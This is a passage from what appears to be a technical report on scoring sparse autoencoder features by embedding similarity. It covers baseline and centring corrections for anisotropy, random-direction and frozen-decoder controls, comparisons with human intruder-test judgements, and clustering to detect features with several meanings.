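They scored each SAE with embeddings from the model it was trained on, so the SAEs changed along with the embedding model. Pach and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they scored the same neurons with two embedding models. CLIP's original neurons averaged about 0.01 with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.48 with CLIP's own.

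The overlap score that Filus and Pokuciński propose avoids embeddings altogether. It counts an SAE feature as active on an image if the feature exceeds its own mean activation on the training data. For images n and m with sets Bₙ and Bₘ, the similarity is the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(n,m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

If features 1, 4, 7 and 9 are active on one image and 1, 4 and 8 on another, the images share two of the five features active on at least one of them, so the overlap is 0.4. A feature's score is the average overlap between pairs of images on which it is active.

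They trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models and compared the two scores feature by feature. The rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. They attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its anisotropy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change the ranking of features. Sparsity evidently matters a great deal, since with the same CLIP embeddings the correlation was 0.22 to 0.54 for SAEs with 10 active features per image and 0.78 to 0.90 for those with 64.

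They also tested whether the scores predict how cleanly one can delete a concept. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 image classes from the feature activations. They then set to zero the features with the largest weights for a class and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. With four features deleted, the drop for CLIP had a correlation of 0.86 with an SAE's mean Jaccard score and 0.65 with the embedding score. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.89 respectively for DINOv3, and 0.62 and 0.75 for BLIP2. With 16 or more features deleted, neither correlation was significant for CLIP.

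Each of these correlations was computed across 18 SAEs that differ in sparsity. An SAE with fewer active features may score higher and also concentrate each class in fewer features, which would produce a correlation even if coherence had no effect on deletion.

The Jaccard score doesn't depend on an embedding model, but it assumes that a feature with one meaning fires alongside much the same other features in the dictionary each time. This assumption fits a feature for bird wings, which tends to occur with features for beaks and feathers, but it fits a feature for "however" poorly, since the word can appear in text on any topic. If the SAE has several near-duplicate features that always fire together, the overlap rises without any gain in coherence. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by looking at the variance of the embeddings, which again requires an embedding model.

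The Jaccard score also has its own offset, because any two images in a feature's active set share at least that feature. The minimum overlap is 1/19 ≈ 0.05 if 10 features are active on each image, and 1/127 ≈ 0.01 if 64 are. This offset may explain part of the advantage of sparser SAEs on this score. Nobody seems to have tried the score on text, where a researcher would first have to decide how to combine the active features of many tokens into one set.

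### Subtracting a baseline or centring the vectors

The most common correction for anisotropy is to subtract the baseline. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how similar a word's vectors are across contexts, then subtracted the average cosine between randomly sampled words, estimated from 1,000 of them. Without this correction, a word whose occurrences had an average cosine of 0.95 would look very stable, even if random words averaged 0.99 and the word's occurrences were less alike than random words.

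For an SAE feature with within-feature similarity S and baseline similarity B, the corrected score is S − B. This removes the offset but not the compression. In the example with related windows, it gives 0.735 − 0.47 = 0.265 under one embedding model and 0.525 − 0.05 = 0.475 under the other, although the windows are equally related in both. Dividing by the remaining room above the baseline corrects this too:

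$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

Both cases now give 0.5. A score of 0 means the windows are no more similar than the baseline, and 1 means they all have the same vector.

Centring removes the shared component from the vectors themselves. The researcher averages the vectors of many random windows to get μ, subtracts it from every vector and rescales the result to length 1:

$$u_i' = \frac{u_i - \mu}{\|u_i - \mu\|}$$

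If the vectors follow the simple model above, μ is the shared part, so subtracting it leaves only rᵢ, and the cosine is again 0.5. De Schamphelaere and colleagues similarly subtract a fixed corpus mean from the subject model's own vectors before measuring how well a text matches a direction.

The mean subtracted from the embeddings has to come from random windows, pooled the same way as the feature's. Centring a feature's windows on their own mean makes the vectors sum to zero, so their average similarity is near −1/(n − 1), or about −0.05 for 20 windows, whatever the feature responds to.

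*IsoScore* (2021) shows that centring the data drives the average cosine between random pairs towards zero however the points are distributed, so a baseline of zero doesn't prove that the vectors spread evenly. Suppose that after centring, one dimension is either 5 or −5 and all the others are tiny. Half of the random pairs then have a cosine near 1 and half near −1. The average is zero, but each cosine reflects little more than whether the two vectors have the same sign in that one dimension. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation over random windows prevents this but can amplify dimensions that contain mostly noise.

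S_adj is the easiest of these corrections to add to an existing pipeline because it needs only two averages. Unlike a common baseline, centring can change the ranking of features because it changes every pair separately. If the two corrections rank the features very differently, it is worth looking at the individual dimensions before trusting either.

### Ranking against matched random sets

A gap above the baseline doesn't show how easily chance could produce it. To find out, the researcher can draw many random sets, each with as many windows as the feature has, and score each set in the same way. If R is the number of random sets and S_b is the score of set b, the share of sets that do at least as well as the feature is

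$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{1 + R}$$

The added 1s count the feature's own set, so p is never zero. If four of 999 random sets score at least as high as the feature, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

Like the baseline windows, the random sets should match the feature's windows in length, source and activation weights. If 12 of a feature's 20 windows come from Wikipedia and 8 from program code, each random set should have the same mix. The weights matter here because a set's score varies much more when two or three heavily weighted windows dominate it.

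The p-value depends on the number of windows as well as on how coherent the feature is. Suppose the cosine of random pairs has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average cosine of a single window with the others has a standard deviation of 0.03. By the standard-error formula from the previous section, the scores of random sets then have a standard deviation of about 0.015 for 20 windows and 0.004 for 200. A gap of 0.03 is therefore about two standard deviations with 20 windows and seven with 200, although it is equally small in both cases. For this reason, results should include both the gap and the p-value. Even if none of the 100,000 features in a dictionary were coherent, about 100 would still reach p = 0.001 by chance.

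Random sets may also be too easy to beat, so the choice of random set can matter. In a study of satellite data, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that represent small patches of the Earth's surface. One feature looked specific to tropical moist forest, which contained 98% of its 2,000 strongest patches, 6.7 times the share among all patches. They then ran a stricter test, in which several features divided all the forest patches between them. They compared this division with 50 random ones made of geographically compact groups of the same sizes. The features' division did not match independent maps of vegetation (p = 0.14) or biomes (p = 0.31) significantly better than the random divisions did. Climate varies smoothly, so almost any compact group of forests has a fairly uniform climate.

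In BERT experiments by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the top sentences for random directions showed patterns about as often as those for neurons. The top windows of any direction are much more compact than windows drawn at random from a corpus, so beating random windows is weak evidence that a feature is special. Comparing the feature's top windows with those of random directions in the subject model is a harder test.

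### A case on text, with two embedding models

De Schamphelaere and colleagues give the fullest published example of baseline subtraction for SAE text. They study a language model trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction in the subject model. To see how varied its output was, they took eight texts per feature from several sources and embedded them with bge-small and mpnet. Their corrected similarity, which they call "specificity", is the median over features of the within-feature average cosine, minus the average cosine of 20,000 random pairs of texts for different features.

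The table gives the bge-small figure first in each cell and the mpnet figure second.

| Source of the eight texts | Specificity | Vendi score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text writer | 0.31 / 0.58 | 2.19 / 3.10 | 0.108 / 0.205 |
| Strongest corpus windows | 0.19 / 0.34 | 2.87 / 4.45 | 0.143 / 0.287 |
| Claude Opus 5, shown those windows | 0.19 / 0.30 | 3.39 / 5.74 | 0.140 / 0.255 |
| Model that describes directions | 0.17 / 0.37 | 1.99 / 3.00 | 0.055 / 0.105 |
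| Text writer retrained on rare features | 0.05 / 0.08 | 4.17 / 7.26 | 0.075 / 0.145 |

The corpus row is closest to this report's measure, although it uses no activation weights. Real activating windows from the same feature were more similar to each other than texts for different features were, by 0.19 under one embedding model and 0.34 under the other. Some of the stored windows overlap within a document, which probably raises both figures a little.

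De Schamphelaere and colleagues compare only the order of the sources across the two embedding models, because the cosines are on different scales. Dividing by 1 − B removes most of that difference. If B is set to the middle of each model's baseline range (0.47 and 0.055), the corpus windows score 0.36 under both models. The trained writer scores 0.58 and 0.61, and the retrained one scores 0.09 and 0.08. The scores differ more for Claude (0.36 and 0.32) and the descriptions (0.32 and 0.39).

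Using a second embedding model shows which rankings depend on the choice of model. Both models put the trained writer first and the retrained one last. But the descriptions score below the corpus windows under bge-small and above them under mpnet. A constant offset between the models couldn't reverse that order, so they differ on which texts are similar. Researchers who score features this way can treat a ranking as reasonably secure if it holds when they change the embedding model, and as undecided if it reverses. Agreement isn't proof, though, because two models can share a weakness, such as representing grammar poorly.

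Text length can also affect similarity, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut the trained writer's texts to 32 tokens. Its specificity fell only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.30 and from 0.58 to 0.57.

Coverage measures how close a feature's other strong windows, ranked 9th to 32nd, are to the nearest of the eight texts, minus the same figure for another feature's texts. The trained writer's texts are the most similar to one another but have lower coverage than the corpus windows. They probably concentrate on one part of what the feature responds to. High similarity within a sample can therefore mean that the sample is narrow.

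### The Vendi score

The table's other measure counts how many different texts a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers measure diversity as an effective number of species. For n texts, put all the cosines in an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and find the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as the shares of n imaginary species. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

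$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all n texts are identical and n if their embeddings are mutually perpendicular. For two texts whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

The Vendi score can distinguish sets of texts that have the same average cosine. Suppose eight texts form two groups of four, with identical embeddings within each group and perpendicular embeddings across groups. Their average cosine is 12/28 ≈ 0.43 and their Vendi score is 2. If every pair instead had a cosine of 0.43, the average would be the same but the Vendi score would be about 5.3.

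Anisotropy distorts this measure too. If every pair among n texts has cosine s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the others are (1 − s)/n. Eight unrelated texts therefore score about 4.9 under bge-small, whose baseline cosine is 0.47, and about 7.9 under mpnet. This explains why the retrained writer's texts, which are barely specific to their features, score 4.17 under bge-small and 7.26 under mpnet. The 4.17 is close to the most that bge-small allows, even though it looks like moderate diversity on a scale that goes up to 8.

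The score also tends to grow with the number of texts, so every feature needs the same number of texts. The compute it requires grows faster than the compute for an average. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives it as proportional to n²d + n³ for n texts and d dimensions, which is trivial for eight texts but not for a thousand texts on each of a million features.

### Chance across a whole dictionary

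A dictionary may score well above random text without having learned meaningful directions, because sparse features respond to selected inputs either way. A second SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values serves as a control.

Benson and colleagues used such a control with the weighted score of Pach and colleagues. Their control, the frozen decoder, is an SAE whose feature directions stay at random values while training adjusts the encoder. They scored SAEs trained on two sets of vectors for the Earth's surface, AlphaEarth and Tessera, by measuring similarity between satellite images of the places where a feature was active. A feature equally active everywhere gives every pair of images the same weight, so its score is the mean similarity of the sample, which they call the uniform level.

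| Features | AlphaEarth: mean | AlphaEarth: best | Tessera: mean | Tessera: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform level | 0.262 | – | 0.262 | – |
| Original dimensions | 0.265 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.280 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.437 | 0.800 | 0.392 | 0.767 |
| Trained, ReLU | 0.472 | 0.807 | 0.464 | 0.798 |
| Trained, BatchTopK | 0.465 | 0.807 | 0.460 | 0.824 |
| Trained, Matryoshka | 0.463 | 0.847 | 0.466 | 0.840 |

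Every trained SAE had a higher mean score than all three runs of the control on both datasets. But the control achieved most of the trained SAEs' gain over the uniform level, with 83% to 87% of it on AlphaEarth and 64% to 66% on Tessera. The best feature's score distinguished trained SAEs from the control less reliably, since the ReLU SAE's best score fell within the range of the control's runs on both datasets. When someone illustrates a dictionary with its most coherent feature, a dictionary of random directions can therefore provide a similar example.

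The frozen-decoder control's best features for three pairs of climate zones had 98% to 99% of their strongest patches in the right zones, slightly more than the trained features. But its feature for dry savanna fired only in the Sahel and missed southern Africa, South America and Australia. A similarity score can't detect this, because a feature that fires on only part of a concept may have inputs that are more alike than those of a feature that covers all of it.

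Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on language models with three such controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly using Gemma 2 2B. One control was the frozen decoder. Another was a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The third was a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random while training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder. They gave 200 features from each SAE a detection score, which measures how well an explanation of a feature picks out the text that activates it. For one SAE design, the average score was 0.90 for the trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version, where guessing would give 0.5.

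This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another, learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still change a soft-frozen direction a great deal. The frozen encoder is a stricter control and did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. It is also the most relevant control for a measure based on activating text, because the encoder determines where a feature fires.

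Another control randomises the subject model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. Features from the random models scored clearly lower at the smallest size, but at 6.9 billion parameters their scores overlapped with those from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

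That last result suggests an explanation. Even in a random network, the same word enters as the same vector each time, and an SAE can find features that fire on that word. To check, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's total activation divides among different tokens. If a share pₜ falls on token t, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy was generally lower in the random models than in the trained ones. In the trained models, it rose in later layers, as we'd expect if features there are more abstract.

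No one seems to have run an embedding score on these random models, but single-token features would probably do well on it. With activation-weighted pooling, the method would compare vectors of the same word. Even with plain averaging, passages that contain "lighthouse" share a subject. A high score would be accurate, because a feature that fires only on "lighthouse" has one meaning even in a network that has learned nothing, but it wouldn't be evidence that training produced the feature. Reporting the entropy beside the similarity score would show how much of a dictionary's coherence comes from single words.

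A random-direction control for text takes little compute. A similarity score depends only on where features fire and how strongly, so the control needs no decoder and no training, whereas Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE. The researcher draws random directions in the subject model's space, sets each one's threshold so that it fires as often as some real feature, and puts the resulting windows through the same embedding, pooling and averaging. Drawing the directions with the same covariance as the subject model's activity, an option Korznikov and colleagues also used, is better because otherwise real features may outscore the random directions too easily. If 5% of the random directions score above 0.3 and 40% of the real features do, the dictionary has far more coherent features than chance would produce, although some of the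 features in that 40% may be no better than random ones.

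## Checking the score against human judgement and labelled meanings

A correctly computed similarity score can be well above its baseline even when a reader sees nothing in common among the windows. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with the activation-weighted score, but they were comparing photographs, not text. The main test on text comes from Paulo and Belrose, who compared an unweighted embedding score with human judgements of 56 SAE features. They trained one SAE on each of four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and took about 14 features from each SAE.

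### Example embedding scoring

Their score measures how well embeddings separate windows that activate a feature from windows that don't. The researcher embeds N activating windows (the set E⁺), all from the same decile of the feature's activations, and N non-activating windows (E⁻). Two more windows serve as queries. One, q⁺, activates the feature and the other, q⁻, doesn't. Each query's average cosine with the other set is subtracted from its average cosine with its own:

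$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q^+, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q^+, e)\right)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q^-, e) - \sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q^-, e)\right)$$

Suppose the activating query has an average similarity of 0.40 with the activating windows and 0.15 with the non-activating ones, so Δ₊ is 0.25. The non-activating query averages 0.20 with the non-activating windows and 0.17 with the activating ones, so Δ₋ is 0.03. Flipping the sign of Δ₋ makes the two comparable, because both numbers then measure how much more similar a query is to the activating windows than to the non-activating ones. The activating query scores 0.25 and the non-activating query scores −0.03, so this pair is ordered correctly. The AUROC is the share of such pairs in which the activating query scores higher.

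An offset that raises every cosine by the same amount cancels out of both differences, so this score needs no separate baseline. It is also a close relative of within-feature similarity. Let S be the average cosine between activating windows, B the average between non-activating windows, and C the average across the two sets. Then, on average,

$$\Delta_+ + \Delta_- = S + B - 2C$$

This is the squared distance between the centroids of activating and non-activating text. If activating windows are about as close to random text as random text is to itself, C roughly equals B, and the sum is roughly S − B, the baseline-corrected score. The AUROC also depends on how much individual windows vary, so the two scores can rank features differently, but evidence about one is still some evidence about the other.

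### The intruder test

For the human standard, Paulo and Belrose adapted the word-intrusion task from topic models. The judge sees five windows of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, comes from text that activates other features but not this one. Marks surround the active tokens in the four windows and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. A feature's score is the share of rounds in which the judge finds the intruder, and random guessing would give 20%.

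Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, usually for 10 to 20 rounds per feature, with the features mixed together and the activation decile hidden. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Weak activations were harder to judge but not meaningless. Accuracy in the lowest decile was up to 20 percentage points lower than in the highest, but well above guessing.

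A feature can have several meanings and still get a good intruder score. Take the invented feature that fires on knitting, sentencing and plate tectonics, and suppose the three are equally common. An ideal judge looks for the window whose topic matches no other. If the four activating windows split two and two, only the intruder is unmatched. If they split three and one, two windows are unmatched and the judge has to guess between them. Over all possible draws, this judge would find the intruder 56% of the time. For a feature with two equally common meanings, the figure is 75%, higher than the average that Paulo and Belrose recorded. Only scores well above 75% point clearly to one meaning, and ten rounds are too few to establish such a score, since a feature with a true accuracy of 75% would get nine or ten right about a quarter of the time.

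### Agreement across 56 features

The table gives the correlations between the scores. Detection and fuzzing both start from a written explanation of the feature.

| Score | Correlation with human accuracy | Correlation with embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on the intruder test | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | – |

The 0.84 is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five language models. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.64 even though it found the intruder only 27% of the time.

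With 56 features, the usual 95% interval for the correlation with human scores is 0.25 to 0.66 for the embedding score and 0.74 to 0.90 for Claude. These intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Noise in the human scores doesn't explain it either. Claude's correlation could not have reached 0.84 unless the human scores were fairly reliable, and correcting for the most noise consistent with that figure would raise the embedding score's correlation only to about 0.57. The data can't establish whether the embedding score is better or worse than detection, which needs a language model and did no better in this comparison.

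Claude had an advantage because it did the same task as the humans, with the same marks. The standard also depends on the judgement of the researchers who designed the test. On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five rounds each, two human judges correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude correlated with them at 0.86 and 0.69.

An earlier version of the embedding score agreed less well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues used a written explanation as the query and measured how well it retrieved activating windows. The score's rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing. The later version may do better because its query is a real window, but the human task also differed, since raters in the earlier study judged how well an explanation fitted a passage.

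More recent checks against human ratings are no larger, and they test language-model judges instead of embeddings. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares its automatic score with two annotators' ratings of 40 features. *C²R* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between GPT-5-mini's scores and those of three annotators on 30 features.

### Context and the firing token

Paulo and Belrose suspect that their embedding scores underestimate how interpretable features are, because the embedding model is small and isn't very sensitive to the firing token.

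There is some evidence against the first reason. Paulo and colleagues replaced a 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one, and their scores didn't improve significantly. They consider the question under-investigated, and both models are far larger than the 22-million-parameter one in the later test. Still, size alone is unlikely to close the gap.

The second reason fits the correlations better. The embedding score correlates most with detection, which is also based on whole passages, and least with fuzzing, which depends on the exact tokens. The differences are small for a sample of 56 features, but they are in the direction we would expect if the second reason were right.

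Comparisons between activation deciles suggest the same. Embeddings barely distinguished a feature's deciles, except for the highest. This may not be a failure, since a feature with the same meaning at every strength should have indistinguishable deciles. But Llama 3.1 70B, which could use the marks, did find a difference. When four windows came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, it picked the intruder 51% of the time. With a strong intruder among weak windows, it did so only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong window looked like the best example of the feature, and a weaker one looked out of place.

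The intruder test may itself reward attention to the firing token. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the test to a model of protein structure, where the "text" is a chain of amino acids. Over 5,640 rounds, their language-model judge found the intruder 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked found it 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model, 16 also passed with the rule. The prompt instructed the judge to start from the identity of the amino acids, and no humans took part, so the result may not carry over to English text. Jedryszek and Crook propose choosing intruders that match on identity, a remedy that also applies to English. For a feature that fires on "bank" in the financial sense, the intruder would contain a marked "bank" in the river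 sense.

If human accuracy on text also depends heavily on the marked words, then part of the drop from 0.84 to 0.48 occurs because people judge mainly those words while the embedding score covers the whole passage. Activation-weighted pooling should narrow the gap, because it gives most of the weight to the firing token. This is a prediction, since the published correlation is for plain whole-window embeddings.

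The reason to accept a weaker score is that it costs less. At the rates Paulo and colleagues used in 2024, scoring 100,000 features on 100 windows each cost about $50 with embeddings, $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and at least $3,600 with simulation. A model as small as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 can also run on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

### Words with known senses

Human ratings depend on what a particular reader notices. An alternative is to use text whose meaning someone has already labelled. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, labelled by whether the word has the same sense in both. The senses match in half the pairs. In one of the other pairs, "space" is where astronauts walk in the first sentence and a gap between teeth in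 the second.

For each sentence, the test finds the SAE feature with the highest activation at the shared word. The two sentences in a pair should have the same strongest feature only if the word has the same sense in both. A public SAE for GPT-2 small got 66% of the pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest feature stayed the same in 94% of the same-sense pairs but changed in only 38% of the different-sense pairs, so it mostly depended on the word rather than its sense. Public SAEs for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B scored 51% and 52%.

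Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the dictionary grew from 8 to 64 times the width of the layer, then levelled off. They conclude that the plain ReLU design separates senses better than two newer designs, JumpReLU (which sets activations below a threshold to zero) and TopK (which keeps a fixed number of the largest). This ranking uses the F1 score, which combines two shares:

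- precision, the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that really have matching senses
- recall, the share of matching pairs that have the same strongest feature

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An SAE whose strongest feature never changed would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67. One JumpReLU version had almost exactly these scores. A TopK version had an F1 of 0.66, but its precision was 0.69, so it partly told senses apart. F1 therefore ranks an SAE that ignores the sense above one that partly tracks it. The ReLU version had a higher F1 than both, at 0.76, but these SAEs were unusually dense. The ReLU version had 531 active features, compared with 32 in the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, so the ranking may not hold at normal sparsity.

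The finding that deeper layers separate senses better also calls for caution. It is based on specificity, the share of different-sense pairs with different strongest features, which rose from about the sixth layer on. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE that picked its strongest feature at random would have a specificity of nearly 100%. The rise could therefore partly mean that the strongest feature becomes less stable in deeper layers.

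This test scores a whole dictionary using one feature per word, and doesn't score individual features. Minegishi and colleagues don't compare the test with text embeddings, but their labels would make that comparison possible. Some features will be strongest for two senses of a word and others for only one, and an embedding score should be lower for the first group. A feature that fires on "space" in any sense might still have a single meaning, the word itself. It would be a failure under the labels, but might be a success under activation-weighted pooling.

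### Categories with known labels

The concept-separability score of Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, needs text sorted into categories, such as news articles labelled by topic or words labelled by part of speech. It measures how differently a feature activates from one category to the next. Let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of its activation in each of k categories, M their average, and H the entropy in bits. The score is a rescaled Jensen–Shannon distance:

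$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are two categories and each activation is either high or low. A feature that is high on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles has a D of 0.73. If the shares are 60% and 40%, D is 0.17.

Fereidouni and colleagues averaged D over all the features of an SAE and over the neurons of the layer it was trained on. For Gemma 2 2B on news in four topics, the average was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets, though by less for emotions (0.32, 0.43 and 0.45). Across models and datasets, separability correlated at 0.77 with how selectively partial suppression of a concept lowered accuracy on the target category.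 This correlation pools neurons with SAEs, so it may largely reflect the difference between the two groups.

The rule that sets D to 1 whenever all of a feature's activations fall in one category favours rare features. A feature that fires on a single article always gets D = 1, and if there are four equally common topics, a feature that fires on two random articles gets it a quarter of the time. Wide SAEs tend to have more rare features, so some of their advantage may come from this rule.

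Fereidouni and colleagues don't compare separability with an embedding score either, and the two would differ on some features by design. They hold that a neuron may still count as monosemantic if it fires on several concepts at clearly different strengths. A feature that fires strongly on football and weakly on mortgages can therefore score well on separability, even though its windows have little in common. A feature for "however" fires in much the same way on every topic, so it scores near 0 despite having one meaning. D is available for each feature before averaging, so comparing the two scores feature by feature would take little extra work.

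### What a correlation of about 0.5 allows

The only direct evidence on text is thus the correlation of 0.48 from Paulo and Belrose. At that correlation, the embedding score accounts for about 23% of the variance in human accuracy (0.48 squared). If both scores are roughly normally distributed, the feature with the higher embedding score would also have the higher human score in 66% of random pairs, compared with 82% for Claude's correlation of 0.84.

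The score is more useful at the extremes. Call a feature "clear" if people find its intruder more than 80% of the time, as they did for a third of the features. Under the same assumption, the shares of clear features would be:

| Features, sorted by embedding score | Share that are clear |
|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 68% |
| All | 33% |
| Lowest tenth | 8% |

Reading the highest tenth first would therefore double the yield of clear features. Discarding the lowest tenth would lose about 2% of the clear features, but discarding the lower half would lose about 28%. These figures are rough because the correlation is uncertain. The share of clear features in the highest tenth would be 50% if the correlation were at the bottom of its interval and 82% if it were at the top.

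Embedding scores suit a two-stage search. Paulo and colleagues recommend using embeddings to roughly separate good explanations from bad ones before refining them, and the same approach works for features. At their prices, embedding 100,000 features and then fuzzing only the highest-scoring tenth would cost about 118 dollars instead of 676. It would find about 6,800 of the 33,000 clear features, which is plenty for supplying good examples but far too few for a complete inventory.

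If Paulo and Belrose are right about the firing token, the features that the first stage misses would mostly be those for particular words and points of grammar. A dictionary with many such features could also score lower on average than an equally interpretable one made up of topic features, and scoring more features wouldn't correct that.

A high score also does not guarantee that a particular feature is coherent. About one in three features in the top-scoring tenth would fall below the 80% mark, so anyone relying on a particular feature needs to read its windows, or at least run the intruder test with a good language model.

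## When one average hides several meanings

An average cosine of 0.37 can come from a feature with one broad meaning or from a feature with two narrow, unrelated meanings. If the second meaning is rare, the average barely falls, and a person reading the windows is likely to miss that meaning too.

### Two meanings in ten windows

Suppose two windows have a cosine of 0.7 if they share a meaning and 0.1 if they don't. Ten windows form 45 pairs. With five windows for each meaning, 20 pairs share a meaning and 25 don't, so the average is

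$$\frac{20 \times 0.7 + 25 \times 0.1}{45} \approx 0.37$$

If nine windows have one meaning and one has the other, 36 pairs share a meaning and 9 don't, and the average is 0.58. That is higher than the invented lighthouse feature's 0.55, even though the lighthouse feature has only one meaning.

For n windows, with n₁ and n₂ for the two meanings, the average is

$$S = 0.7 - 0.6 \times \frac{2 n_1 n_2}{n(n-1)}$$

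The fraction is the share of pairs that mix the two meanings. When 98 windows have one meaning and two have the other, only 4% of pairs are mixed, so the average is 0.68 instead of 0.70.

Weighting by activation hides the rare meaning further if the feature also fires weakly on it. If the nine windows have an activation of 10 and the odd one has 2, a mixed pair has a weight of 20, while a pair from the main meaning has a weight of 100. Mixed pairs then hold 5% of the total weight instead of 20%, and the average rises from 0.58 to 0.67. The remaining drop of 0.03 is smaller than the standard error of 0.046 in the earlier example with 20 windows.

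A transport feature might have windows about trains, ferries and tunnels, with a cosine of 0.37 between every pair. Its average would match that of the five-five split, and ranking by average similarity would put it well below the nine-one split, even though it is the only one of the three with a single meaning.

### The distribution of similarities

A histogram of the 45 cosines distinguishes the five-five split, which has peaks at 0.7 and 0.1, from the transport feature, which has a single peak at 0.37. Real cosines vary around these values, though, and two equal peaks merge into one when the standard deviation of each exceeds about half the distance between them.

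Averaging each window's cosines with the other nine is better at finding a rare meaning. In the nine-one split, the window with the rare meaning averages 0.10 and the others average 0.63. But in the five-five split every window averages 0.37, the same as in the transport feature, so this check does not detect an even split.

The Vendi score measures variety, so it can't substitute for a count of meanings. It is higher for the transport feature (6.9) than for the five-five split (4.8).

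### Clustering the windows

Clustering is a direct way to look for the groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with each window in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the smallest remaining distance exceeds a threshold. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the five-five split, distances are 0.3 within a meaning and 0.9 between meanings, so any threshold between those values gives two clusters.

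The same threshold can fail on the transport feature, where every distance is 0.63. A threshold of 0.7 puts all ten windows in one cluster, but 0.5 leaves each window in its own cluster. A range of thresholds is therefore worth trying. Two clusters that persist from 0.3 to 0.9 are much better evidence of two meanings than two that appear only between 0.50 and 0.52.

A threshold also doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another, because anisotropy shrinks the distances. If a second model adds a shared component of 0.47, the distance between the two unrelated meanings falls from 0.9 to 0.48, so a threshold of 0.5 merges them.

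K-means clustering needs no threshold, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm assigns each window to the nearest of k centroids, recomputes the centroids, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It always returns k clusters, even for a feature with one meaning, so the researcher then has to compare them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) embeds passages that strongly activate a neuron or SAE feature, divides them into five clusters with k-means, and has a language model describe each one. If the clusters are very similar, the feature gets a low polysemanticity score, so the five clusters needn't correspond to five meanings.

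### Comparing the clusters

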